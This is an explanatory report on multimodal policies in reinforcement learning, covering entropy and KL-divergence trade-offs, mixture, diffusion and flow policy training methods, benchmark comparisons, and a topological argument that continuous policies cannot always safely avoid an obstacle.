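# Multimodal Policies in Reinforcement Learning: Safety, Robustness and Verification

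## What does it mean for a policy to keep several actions open?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the control program of a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. A policy is multimodal when, in at least some situations, that distribution has two or more separate peaks, or modes. For example, a car's policy is multimodal if, when the car comes up behind a stalled lorry, it would pass on the left about half the time and on the right the other half, but almost never steer straight at the lorry. This report does not use the other AI meaning of "multimodal", which describes systems that handle images and sound as well as text.

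Many standard algorithms for continuous control, where an action is a number such as a steering angle rather than a choice from a short list, produce policies with a single peak. Islam and Huber (2025), in *Categorical Policies*, attribute this to the common practice of representing the policy as one bell curve. This is often harmless, but when a disastrous action lies between two safe ones, a policy that cannot represent the safe actions separately may settle on the middle. However, a policy that chooses partly at random is harder to predict, test and prove anything about.

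### The obstacle in the road

A vehicle driving towards an obstacle in the middle of a road can pass it on either side. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) builds its argument on this case, and versions of it recur throughout the literature. The case is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, gives the standard definitions.

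The state is a complete description of the situation, here the vehicle's position and speed and the obstacle's position. An observation may omit part of the state, as when a camera misses an oncoming car. The action is a steering command *a*, a single number where −1 is a clean pass on the left, +1 is a clean pass on the right and 0 is straight on. The vehicle hits the obstacle if the command is between −0.5 and 0.5.

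After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The return is the total reward over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that a collision gives a reward of −100, and that getting past gives 10 minus 50 times the squared distance between the command and the nearer of −1 and +1. The subtraction penalizes passing too close or swinging too wide. Suppose also that this one command determines the whole outcome, so the return equals the reward.

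Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. In the example, Q is 10 at both −1 and +1, and −100 at 0. In a real task these values are unknown, so the agent trains a second network, the critic, to estimate them. The policy network, or actor, then shifts probability towards actions with high estimated Q.

A deterministic policy returns one fixed action for each state, while a stochastic policy returns a distribution over actions and draws one from it. In the common Gaussian policy, a network outputs the centre of a bell curve, training sets its width, and the action is the centre plus random noise scaled by that width.

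### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The terms stochastic, high-entropy, expressive and multimodal describe different properties of a policy, though writers tend to conflate them. The differences are easy to see in numerical examples.

Stochastic means only that chance enters the choice. A Gaussian policy centred on +1 is stochastic, and it always goes right.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. For a policy π in state *s* it is

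H(π) = −∫ π(a|s) log π(a|s) da,

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. With continuous actions the figure can be negative, which happens when the probability crowds into a short interval, so only comparisons carry meaning. Take a target distribution with half its mass in a bell curve at −1 and half in another at +1, each with standard deviation 0.1. Its entropy is about −0.19 nats. One wide bell curve with the same mean (0) and the same variance (1.01) has about 1.42 nats. The wide curve has more entropy and fewer modes.

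| Steering policy | Modes | Entropy (nats) | Samples that hit the obstacle | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow curve at +1 | 1 | −0.88 | under 1 in a million | 9.5 |
| Two narrow curves, at −1 and +1 | 2 | −0.19 | under 1 in a million | 9.5 |
| One wide curve at 0 | 1 | 1.42 | 38% | −41 |
| Flat between −3 and +3 | none | 1.79 | 17% | −53 |

A policy with two modes can also have low entropy. If the two narrow curves each had a standard deviation of 0.01, the entropy would fall to −2.49 nats, well below that of the single curve in the top row, but the policy could still pass the obstacle on either side. Wang, Liu and Pan (2025) point out in *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* that an entropy bonus pushes a policy towards uniformity and does not specifically encourage separate modes, so they reward the distance between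 sampled actions instead.

A policy is expressive if its form can represent complicated distributions over actions. The main current examples are diffusion and flow policies, which use a learned process to turn random noise into an action. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) considers expressiveness alongside two other requirements for a policy class, fast sampling and computable action probabilities, and describes the risk that a more expressive class may be statistically harder to learn.

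A policy that can represent several actions may still use only one after training. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) gives an example from a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, which started with a frozen generative policy that could produce several routes. An existing method, DSRL, adapted this policy by learning which noise to feed into it. After 50,000 steps, the trajectories had collapsed onto a single dominant path, although the network could still represent the other routes.

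"Multimodal" describes the shape of a policy's action distribution in a given state. It is easy to misapply the term to behaviour across states. A vehicle that always goes left when it starts left of centre, and right when it starts right of centre, will show both manoeuvres over a day's driving, but its policy has one action per state and is not multimodal. A system can also learn a multimodal distribution and then act deterministically. Zou and colleagues, for example, train a policy made of several bell curves and execute the centre of the curve with the greatest weight.

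### Fitting one curve to two peaks

What happens when a policy with one mode must imitate a target with two? The answer depends on how training measures the mismatch. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q* it is

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)] da,

which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order matters. Forward KL puts the target first and reverse KL puts the policy first.

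Forward KL averages over the target's actions. Its penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability approaches zero on actions the target might take, so the policy must cover all of them. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own actions. It heavily penalises the policy for taking actions the target does not, but only lightly for leaving out part of the target. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) offers a mnemonic: forward KL fits the full target, while reverse KL can restrict it. If the policy class can represent the target exactly, both directions have the same solution, so the choice should not affect where training ends up.

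A single bell curve cannot represent the obstacle target, and forward and reverse KL favor different approximations. Forward KL is smallest for the curve that matches the target's mean and variance, a result that *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) derives explicitly for Gaussian policies. That is the wide curve in the table, which has a forward KL of about 1.6 nats, against 99 for a narrow curve on one side of the obstacle. However, about 38% of the wide curve's samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where the obstacle is and where the target puts almost no probability. Reverse KL favors the narrow curve, at 0.69 nats against about 18 for the wide one.

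In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem with the example of a racing driver who sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the expert's actions, minimises forward KL, and with a Gaussian policy of fixed width the learner drives into the obstacle. They favour reverse KL, arguing that one good route is enough for many tasks and that a policy which fails to copy the expert fully should fail predictably.

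However, minimizing reverse KL does not always select a single peak. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows a bell curve, fitted by reverse KL to a two-peaked target, that spreads across both peaks. Copying one of two equal peaks gives a reverse KL of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a wide fit is better only if its reverse KL is lower than that. This can happen when the peaks are close together and the valley between them is shallow, but in the obstacle example the wide fit's reverse KL is far above log 2.

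Mode averaging blends two good actions into a third that may be bad, while mode collapse loses all but one of the modes that the data or the reward would support. The distinction matters for safety because the vehicle that averages crashes, while the one that collapses to a single mode drives past the obstacle. The literature does not always use the terms this way. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) calls averaging "mode collapse", but its analysis of averaging is still useful. A network that minimises squared error predicts the mean action, and its remaining error is the sum of the variation within each mode and the variation between the modes' centres. For the obstacle target, those parts are 0.01 and 1.00, so about 99% of the error comes from predicting an action between the two ways round.

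It is less clear than the example suggests how often this hurts in practice. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) tested the obstacle case in a controlled experiment, comparing five kinds of policy that sample an action with one that averages, using 400 demonstrations per setting. With two routes around the obstacle, the sampling policies' success rate was 72 percentage points higher. The gap vanished when the average of the two routes also reached the goal, and it shrank when the starting position hinted at which way to go. Yang then used measured multimodality to predict where sampling would help on other robot tasks, but the predictions were wrong on all six datasets of one standard suite. Chan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two KL directions on common benchmarks. They suspect that good actions in those benchmarks mostly form a single cluster. If so, the benchmarks are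 a weak test of cases with an obstacle in the middle.

### Paying for variety

Imitation takes its target from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can produce a two-peaked target out of the reward itself, and the usual route is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the objective as

maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

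where the coefficient α sets how much a nat of entropy is worth in reward. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α):

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Q here is the "soft" version, which counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards.

The reason is short. Write out the reverse KL between any policy π and this formula, multiply by α and rearrange, and the result is

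E[Q] + α H(π) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ exp(Q/α)/Z).

The left side is the objective to be maximised in a given state. On the right, the first term does not depend on the policy and the second is never positive. The objective is therefore largest when the KL divergence is zero, that is, when the policy equals the formula.

For the vehicle with α = 1, Q near each clean pass is 10 − 50(|a| − 1)². Its exponential gives a pair of bell curves at −1 and +1 with standard deviation 0.1, which is the target used so far. A policy that keeps both sides open has an expected reward of 9.5 and an entropy of −0.19, for a total of 9.31. A policy that keeps only one side open has the same expected reward but an entropy of −0.88, for a total of 8.62. The difference is log 2, so keeping the second side open adds only 0.69α to the objective.

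The entropy bonus has a limited effect when one side earns more than the other. If passing on the right earned one point less, the formula would give odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the left at α = 1, and about 22,000 to 1 at α = 0.1. As α goes to zero, the objective becomes that of ordinary reinforcement learning. With a large α, the policy that is best for reward plus entropy may not be the one that is best for reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that this gap can persist even after training has fully converged.

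A policy that can represent only one mode will not learn two, even if the objective favours two. Soft actor-critic, the best-known maximum-entropy algorithm, normally uses a Gaussian policy and reverse KL, so the best it can do on this target is cover one mode, with a value of 8.62. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a direct test on a small control task where the reward has the same two symmetric optima in every state. The action distribution of soft actor-critic with a Gaussian policy ended 927 nats from the ideal one, while a diffusion version of the algorithm came within 3.7 nats.

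### Why one action is enough in theory

Without an entropy bonus, a policy in theory has no need for a second mode, because every fully observed decision problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) cites this result from Puterman's textbook on decision processes. In any state, the expected return of a stochastic policy is a weighted average of the Q values of its actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of those values. Moving all the probability onto the best action in every state therefore cannot lower the return. (With continuous actions, a best action has to exist.) The result depends on full observation because the state then contains everything relevant to the future, so the policy has nothing to hedge against.

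The vehicle that always steers exactly +1 earns 10. One that chooses −1 or +1 by coin toss also earns 10, and no policy earns more. Once a critic is estimating the values, though, one action will nearly always get a slightly higher estimate, and maximising reward does nothing to preserve the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-return objective itself. The common remedy is a KL penalty that ties the policy to a reference policy, but it counteracts this pressure without removing it and needs careful tuning.

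Haarnoja and colleagues give three reasons to want a policy with more than one mode: better exploration during training, a better starting point for learning related skills, and more ways to recover when something disturbs the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a maze in which a policy that has learned only the shortest route fails when someone blocks that route. In Islam and Huber's example, an agent that makes coffee with liquid milk finds none left and needs to know that it can use powdered milk instead.

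These illustrations are weaker evidence for keeping several actions open than they seem. If the agent can see that the milk has run out, it is in a different state, and a deterministic policy can have a different action for that state. The optimal deterministic policy already covers every change that the agent can observe and has learned to handle. A second mode can help instead when the agent meets changes that training never included, when its sensors miss relevant facts, or when opponents learn which side the vehicle favours and park there. Ordinary neural networks may also be unable to represent the optimal deterministic policy described by the theorem. That policy may have to jump from hard left to hard right when the vehicle's position shifts by a centimetre, whereas an ordinary network's output changes smoothly. Zou and colleagues prove that in some layouts no smooth rule avoids the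 obstacle from every starting point.

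## How are such policies built and trained?

Policy forms that can represent separate peaks are harder to train by reward. Many standard training methods need the probability of a given action, which is harder to compute for more flexible forms.

### Listing the modes

The smallest change to a Gaussian policy is to give it several bell curves. In a mixture of Gaussians, the network outputs a centre μᵢ, a width σᵢ and a weight wᵢ for each of *n* curves, and

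π(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ N(a; μᵢ, σᵢ²).

To act, the policy picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws an action from it. Two curves at −1 and +1, each with weight ½, represent the two ways round the obstacle exactly, and the formula gives the probability of any action directly. However, the designer must choose *n* in advance, so a policy with two curves cannot represent three well-separated routes.

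Islam and Huber add a discrete choice before the Gaussian. One network takes the state and draws a label for the behaviour, and a second network takes only the label and outputs the centre and width of a Gaussian. A single label with a few dozen values would be too coarse for fine control, so they draw N labels with M values each, which allows M^N combinations. Ten labels with four values each give about a million. Because the second network doesn't receive the state, the labels must carry everything about the state that the action depends on. Many combinations may therefore differ only by a slight change in steering, and most are not distinct alternatives such as passing left or right.

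The discrete draw makes training harder because networks learn by backpropagation, which passes derivatives backwards from the outcome to the weights, and a draw from a list has no useful derivative. Islam and Huber tried two workarounds. Straight-through estimation makes the discrete draw when acting but treats it as the identity function when computing derivatives, which adds some bias. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the draw with a smooth approximation, which adds variance. On six simulated control tasks with five training runs each, the categorical policies matched or beat a Gaussian policy, and the straight-through version did better than Gumbel-Softmax on all six. The comparison does not isolate the effect of having several modes, because the categorical policy also passes all its information through a discrete bottleneck that the Gaussian policy lacks.

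### Scoring every action

An energy-based policy scores every possible action and makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, without an explicit list of modes. The maximum-entropy solution exp(Q/α)/Z is one such policy. Its scores come from the critic, and it can have as many peaks as Q.

Jain, Akhound-Sadegh and Ravanbakhsh (2024), in *Sampling from Energy-based Policies using Diffusion*, describe sampling actions directly from an energy-based policy as intractable in continuous action spaces, and give this as the reason most methods use Gaussians instead. Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) rejected random-walk sampling as too slow for an agent that must act in real time. They trained a separate network that takes the state and a random draw *z* and outputs an action, a = f(s, z). Their training method, Stein variational gradient descent, moves a batch of sampled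 actions towards higher Q while pushing them apart, and the network learns to reproduce those moves. Diffusion and flow policies also turn a state and a random draw into an action, but they do it in many small steps instead of one.

### Turning noise into an action

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise. During training, the algorithm takes a recorded action, adds a random amount of noise and trains the network to predict what it added. To act, the policy draws xᴷ from a standard bell curve and then, for k = K down to 1, computes

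xᵏ⁻¹ = μₖ(xᵏ, ε(xᵏ, k, s)) + σₖ ξₖ.

Here ε is the network's noise prediction, μₖ is a fixed formula that subtracts part of it, and ξₖ is a little fresh noise. The last value, x⁰, is the action. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard et al., 2024) reports that such policies often use up to 100 steps. In robotics the output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before it samples again.

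A flow policy learns a velocity instead. Training draws noise *z* and a recorded action *a* and places a point on the straight line between them, at a time *t* between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t) z + t a.

A point moving along this line has the constant velocity a − z, so the network *v* learns by minimising

E ‖v(xₜ, t, s) − (a − z)‖².

To act, the policy starts with a random noise sample *x* at *t* = 0 and repeats x ← x + v(x, t, s)/K, increasing *t* by 1/K each time, until *t* = 1. *VINE* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps.

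Squared error trains the flow network to predict an average, as it does a one-step imitator, but the flow network averages only over velocities at the same point and time. Near *t* = 0, a noisy point could have come from many different actions, so the network predicts an average of the velocities toward them. As *t* grows, the point's position shows which mode of the action distribution it belongs to, so the average no longer mixes velocities toward different modes.

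### Two noise draws, worked by hand

Suppose the recorded drivers steer to exactly −1 half the time and exactly +1 the other half. The best possible velocity network then has a formula:

v(x, t) = (m − x)/(1 − t), with m = tanh(t x/(1 − t)²).

The quantity *m* is the average of the two target actions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy point *x*. In an example with four steps, the point starts at a noise draw of 0.40. At t = 0 the point carries no information about the target, so m = 0, the velocity is −0.40 and the point moves to 0.40 − 0.40/4 = 0.30. At t = 0.25, *m* is 0.13, the velocity is (0.13 − 0.30)/0.75 = −0.22, and the point moves to 0.24. At t = 0.5, *m* is 0.45 and the velocity turns positive, which moves the point to 0.35. At t = 0.75, *m* is almost exactly 1, and the last step moves the point to *m*. A draw of −0.80 reaches the left target in the same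 way.

| Noise draw | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 1.00 (pass right) |
| −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.49 | −0.62 | −1.00 (pass left) |
| 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.50 (edge of the obstacle) |

In the third row, draws between about −0.05 and 0.05, which are 4% of all draws, end inside the obstacle. The network is perfect here, so the error comes entirely from taking too few steps. With one step, every draw ends at exactly 0, which is mode averaging again. With two steps, 42% of draws collide, and with ten, only about one in 10,000 does. More steps cannot remove the problem completely, because any action that varies continuously with *z* and reaches both −1 and +1 must pass through 0 for some draw.

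Some one-step policies avoid this fault, depending on what they learn. *Simple Flow Gradient* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that learns the average velocity over the whole path, so that one evaluation reaches the same point as many small steps. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (Koirala and Fleming, 2025) trains a network to jump from any noisy point straight to the recorded action, again with squared error. At pure noise, the average action minimizes that loss, so in the obstacle case something else, such as the critic term in the objective, would have to push the policy to one side.

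### The missing action probability

Diffusion and flow policies are both deterministic functions of the observation and a noise draw, a = f(s, z). For a flow policy, *z* is the starting point, while for a diffusion policy it also includes the fresh noise of every step. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) uses this by drawing all the noise first, treating it as part of the state, and training the rest of the chain as an ordinary deep network.

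Drawing an action this way is easy, but computing its probability is not. If *f* is invertible and the action is a single number, then

π(a|s) = p(z) / |∂f/∂z|,

where p(z) is the density of the noise. In the worked example *f* is almost flat for draws well to the right of zero, so a wide range of noise lands on nearly the same steering command and the density there is very high. With many action dimensions the derivative becomes a matrix, and the policy has to add up the trace of such a matrix along the entire path. *Generative Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this orders of magnitude more expensive than the Gaussian formula, and numerically fragile.

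When a diffusion policy adds fresh noise at each step, many noise sequences lead to the same action. Psenka, Escontrela and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Diffusion Model Policy from Rewards via Q-Score Matching*, write the probability of an action as an integral over every possible sequence of intermediate points, which quickly becomes infeasible to compute as the number of steps grows. Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), so it is also hard to compute, but Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints*, compute it for a flow policy by adding the average rate at which the flow spreads points apart to the entropy of the noise.

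This rules out several standard tools. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each action's probability under the new and old policies, and maximum-entropy training needs the probability to compute its entropy bonus. The ordinary diffusion loss doesn't need the probability, but it does need example actions from the policy it is meant to copy. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Diffusion Actor-Critic* that an agent learning online can't supply these examples, because the target is an optimal policy it hasn't learned yet.

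*Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early way to create training examples for a diffusion policy. The method takes actions the agent has already tried, moves each one slightly in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate, and refits the policy to the improved actions. In a test with four goals placed symmetrically around the agent, the diffusion policy headed for all four, while three standard algorithms did not.

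### Following the critic's slope

Q-score matching, which Psenka and colleagues introduced, avoids the probability by working with its slope. The score of a distribution is the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the action. For the maximum-entropy policy it is

∇ₐ log π(a|s) = ∇ₐQ(s, a)/α,

because the constant Z does not depend on the action and drops out. A diffusion network already predicts something equivalent to a score, so training can match it to the critic's slope directly:

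minimise E ‖Ψ(s, x) − ∇ₐQ(s, x)/α‖²,

where Ψ is the network and *x* is a noised action. Each update differentiates through one call of the network instead of the whole chain. On control tasks of easy to medium difficulty, Psenka and colleagues matched and sometimes beat two standard algorithms, including soft actor-critic.

The formula is exact for finished actions but not for noised ones. A half-denoised point is a blend of an action and noise, and the critic's value there is a poor guide to where the point should move. In the obstacle example, a noised value of 0.3 falls where every command crashes and Q is flat, so the slope gives no direction. At 2.5 the slope is −150 with α = 1, while the correct score for pure noise is −2.5. The exact target would average exp(Q/α) over all the finished actions that could have produced the noisy point. *FlowRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy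 and benchmark of these methods, derives this correction and describes ways to estimate it. In its tests on simulated walking and running, plain Q-score matching underperformed and was noticeably unstable.

Adjoint matching, a newer method, takes the critic's gradient at the finished action, where it is meaningful, and carries it back along the denoising path to give each step its own target. According to *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Q-learning with adjoint matching does this without differentiating through the policy it is optimising, which avoids a main source of instability. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) applies adjoint matching to maximum-entropy training.

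### Differentiating through the whole chain

The direct alternative is to treat all K steps as one deep network and adjust its weights so that Q(s, f(s, z)) rises. For a flow policy, the chain rule gives

∇_θ Q = Σₖ (1/K) · ∇ₐQ · ∂x_K/∂xₖ₊₁ · ∂v(xₖ)/∂θ,

where θ stands for the network's weights. The factor ∂x_K/∂xₖ₊₁ measures how strongly the final action depends on an earlier point, and it is a product of one term per remaining step.

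That product can explode or vanish. In the worked example with four steps, a small change in a noise draw near 0 grows elevenfold before it reaches the action. With ten steps it grows about 4,500-fold. For the draw of 0.40, which settles firmly on the right, the change shrinks to less than a hundredth of its original size. So the extra steps that keep the vehicle out of the obstacle also make training more erratic for draws near the boundary between left and right. Gao, Chen and colleagues saw a similar conflict on four locomotion tasks. A method that differentiates through the chain got worse beyond five steps, while Q-score matching and a regression method kept improving up to 50 steps.

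Researchers disagree about how much of the instability comes from the chain itself. Yang, Han and colleagues blame the sampler, which follows one path from one noise draw. Their method, VINE, estimates the finished action at each step, mixes in fresh noise and continues from there. On 40 tasks from OGBench, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, VINE averaged 60, while an older method that differentiates through the chain averaged 12. In a separate test, VINE produced smaller and steadier gradients than the standard sampler. However, it scored only 4 on one group of block-moving tasks, where the best method scored 74.

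A long chain can amplify gradients, but Tang and colleagues found that training could still collapse after they removed the chain. They took a one-step policy that succeeded about half the time at a simulated tool-hanging task and updated it directly with the critic's gradient. Its success rate fell to zero within the first evaluations. Moving the weights along that gradient by just 0.01% of their size halved the success rate. To prevent this, they limited how far the policy's actions could change after each episode, measured on a fixed set of states and noise draws. With that limit, the mean score on seven manipulation tasks reached 0.98, compared with 0.93 for the best of six other methods.

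### Copying the actions that score well

Regression weighted by the critic never differentiates Q. The algorithm samples candidate actions from the current policy, asks the critic for their values, and repeats the ordinary diffusion or flow training with each candidate weighted by exp(Q/τ), where τ sets how strongly the best ones dominate. Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently expressive network, the exact minimum is the old policy multiplied by these weights and rescaled:

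π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

Repeated updates compound small errors. If the critic wrongly favours one side by 0.1 and the error persists, fifty updates at τ = 1 change even odds to about 150 to 1. Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues add an entropy constraint and adjust τ so that a few candidates never carry all the weight. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization*, describe balancing greediness and stability as a common difficulty of weighted regression.

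A second weakness is that this method can only reinforce actions it samples. A few dozen samples cover the range of a single steering command well, but they leave most combinations untried for a robot with twenty joints. In Gao, Chen and colleagues' tests, Soft Diffusion Actor-Critic performed worse relative to ordinary soft actor-critic as the number of action dimensions grew, while two methods that use the critic's slope stayed competitive.

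### Treating each denoising step as a decision

The probability of a finished diffusion action is hard to compute, but each denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its probability is easy to compute. Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization (DPPO), by Ren and colleagues, therefore treats each denoising step as a small decision nested inside the robot's real decisions, and applies PPO to the combined sequence. The reward arrives only at the last denoising step, when the robot moves.

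Treating each denoising step as a decision makes the sequence much longer. An episode of 200 robot decisions with 100 denoising steps each becomes 20,000 decisions, and training has to assign credit for the reward among them. Psenka and colleagues expected this to be inefficient, and in their experiments policy gradients did much worse than Q-score matching. Ren and colleagues, however, got good results with policy gradients. Their method, DPPO, had the strongest overall results among those they compared, including policy gradients on Gaussian and mixture policies. Much of the difference is because Ren and colleagues fine-tuned policies that had already learned from demonstrations, while Psenka and colleagues trained from scratch. DPPO also gives less weight to the noisier early denoising steps, and often only the last few need training.

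Other methods approximate the probability of the finished action. FPO, for example, uses the change in flow-matching loss as a stand-in for the change in log-probability. Gao, Chen and colleagues found that an improved version of FPO occasionally collapsed. They traced the failure to actions with worse-than-average returns, because the algorithm can always improve its objective by increasing the flow loss on those actions, without limit. In their tests on four robot tasks trained from scratch, PPO with a plain Gaussian policy gave the best and most stable results.

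### Editing what a base policy proposes

The last approach leaves reward out of the generative policy's training. *EXPO* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion policy only by imitation. A small Gaussian policy then learns to add a correction to each action the diffusion policy proposes, with each component of the correction limited to between −β and β. To act, the agent samples N proposals, edits each one, and executes whichever of the 2N original and edited actions has the highest estimated Q. The diffusion policy continues to imitate the actions the agent collects, but no critic gradient passes through its denoising chain. On 12 tasks, EXPO needed on average two to three times less experience than earlier methods.

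The method depends on the actions the base policy proposes. If no demonstrator ever passed on the left, a small β cannot turn a right-hand pass into a left-hand one. A large β can let a critic's error turn a safe action into an unsafe one. Dong and colleagues use values from 0.05 to 0.7. In the obstacle example, an edit of 0.7 could move a clean pass at 1.0 to 0.3, inside the obstacle, if the critic wrongly rated the action at 0.3 highly.

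Picking the action with the highest Q also removes much of the variety in the base policy's proposals. Suppose the base policy proposes left and right equally often, and the critic rates every right-hand action slightly higher. With eight proposals, the vehicle goes left only when all eight are on the left, about 0.4% of the time. Dong and colleagues also offer a version that picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of a multiple of Q, and it helped when demonstrations were scarce.

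DSRL, the noise-steering method from *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also leaves the base policy unchanged. Yang, Han and colleagues compared several of these methods on a real robot that had to pick up a plug and insert it into a socket. VINE succeeded in all 20 trials, EXPO in 19 and DSRL in 17. Twenty trials are too few to show whether VINE is more reliable than EXPO, but VINE took 20 minutes of fine-tuning while EXPO took 50, and people had to intervene in 19% of VINE's training steps compared with 56% of EXPO's.

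### Steps, speed and scores

Gao, Chen and colleagues measured the speed of all the methods on one simulated running task, using the same software and graphics processor.

| Method | How it trains | Training updates per second | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | Gaussian policy | 1,242 | 2,623 |
| Q-score matching | Critic's slope | 676 | 1,286 |
| DACER | Through the chain | 603 | 728 |
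| Soft Diffusion Actor-Critic | Weighted regression | 256 | 1,220 |
| DPMD | Weighted regression | 126 | 1,313 |

The generative policies produce actions at a quarter to half the speed of the Gaussian one. The gap in training speed is wider, up to tenfold, because the regression methods sample many candidates for every update. Software matters at least as much as the choice of method. Rewriting one diffusion algorithm in a faster framework raised its speed from 92 to 1,397 actions per second. However, these results come from small networks on a simulated task, and each extra step takes more computation in a larger network.

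The benefit of the extra computation depends on where the data come from. In Gao, Chen and colleagues' tests of learning from fixed recordings, the diffusion methods trained by reward clearly beat an established non-diffusion method. On one set of mediocre running data, the best diffusion method scored 71 and the established method scored 47. In online training on locomotion tasks, two regression methods did best overall, but soft actor-critic remained competitive on most tasks. Even with recordings, a generative policy does not always do better. In Yang, Han and colleagues' OGBench comparison, a Gaussian baseline averaged 49, ahead of eleven of the fourteen other methods.

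## When can no continuous policy be safe?

A policy is continuous if a small enough change in the state produces only a small change in the action, as with ordinary neural networks. Zou and colleagues prove that in some layouts, every continuous policy has at least one starting point from which the vehicle hits the obstacle or does not reach its goal in time.

In a one-step version of the problem, suppose the policy steers −1 from the left side of the road and +1 from the right. As the vehicle's position shifts from left to right, a continuous policy must output every command in between, including those from −0.5 to 0.5 that hit the obstacle. If the command can change by at most L per metre of sideways position, the band of positions that lead to a crash is at least 1/L metres wide. With L = 100, that is one centimetre, and a larger L can narrow the band but not eliminate it.

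This vehicle could steer +1 from every start, and that policy is continuous and safe. So the example only shows that a continuous policy cannot safely use both sides of the obstacle. Showing that no continuous policy is safe requires a layout where neither side is safe from every start.

### A loop of starting points

The proof uses two concepts, the reachable set and contractibility. The reachable set contains every state the system can reach by following the policy from any permitted start, paired with the time the system reaches it. Zou and colleagues call a set contractible if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without touching a forbidden state. An open patch of road is contractible, but a ring of positions around an obstacle is not, because a loop around the obstacle cannot shrink to a point without crossing it.

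They prove two theorems:

- **Suboptimality.** If the best routes from all the starts together form a reachable set that is not contractible, no continuous policy can follow those routes.
- **Infeasibility.** If the set of starts is not contractible and the goal region is, no continuous policy keeps the vehicle safe and brings it to the goal by the deadline from every start.

The suboptimality theorem applies to the ordinary road. Vehicles do best to pass the obstacle on the side where they start, left or right. Joined through the starting area and the goal, their routes enclose the obstacle. A continuous policy can still be safe, but only by sending every vehicle round the same side, so some take a long detour.

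The proof of the infeasibility theorem starts by assuming that the vehicle's response *f* and the policy π are both Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. If those multiples are L_f and L_π, the combined system dx/dt = f(x, π(x)) is also Lipschitz, with a multiple of at most L_f(1 + L_π). A standard theorem on differential equations then implies that there is exactly one trajectory from each starting point, and that the vehicle's position at any later time depends continuously on where it started.

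Suppose vehicles start at the same time from every point of a loop around the obstacle, and ignore collisions between them. Because neighbouring vehicles stay neighbours, they form a closed loop at every later moment. If every vehicle avoided the obstacle and was in the goal region at the deadline, the whole loop would lie inside that region, where it could shrink to a point. The original loop could then be shrunk to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible. At least one vehicle must therefore crash or fail to arrive in time.

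Counting how many times the loop winds around the obstacle gives the same answer. The count is one at the start and zero at the end. Because it is always a whole number, it cannot change gradually, so it can only change when some vehicle drives through the obstacle.

A row of starting positions across the road in front of the obstacle is contractible, so the infeasibility theorem does not apply to it directly. But no continuous policy can be safe if the leftmost vehicle is already too close to the obstacle to cross to the right in time, and the rightmost too close to cross to the left. The leftmost vehicle must then pass on the left and the rightmost on the right, so the routes enclose the obstacle and the same proof applies. This case is an inference from the proof, but it is probably more common in driving than the theorem's own case, because few driving tasks begin from a full ring of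 positions.

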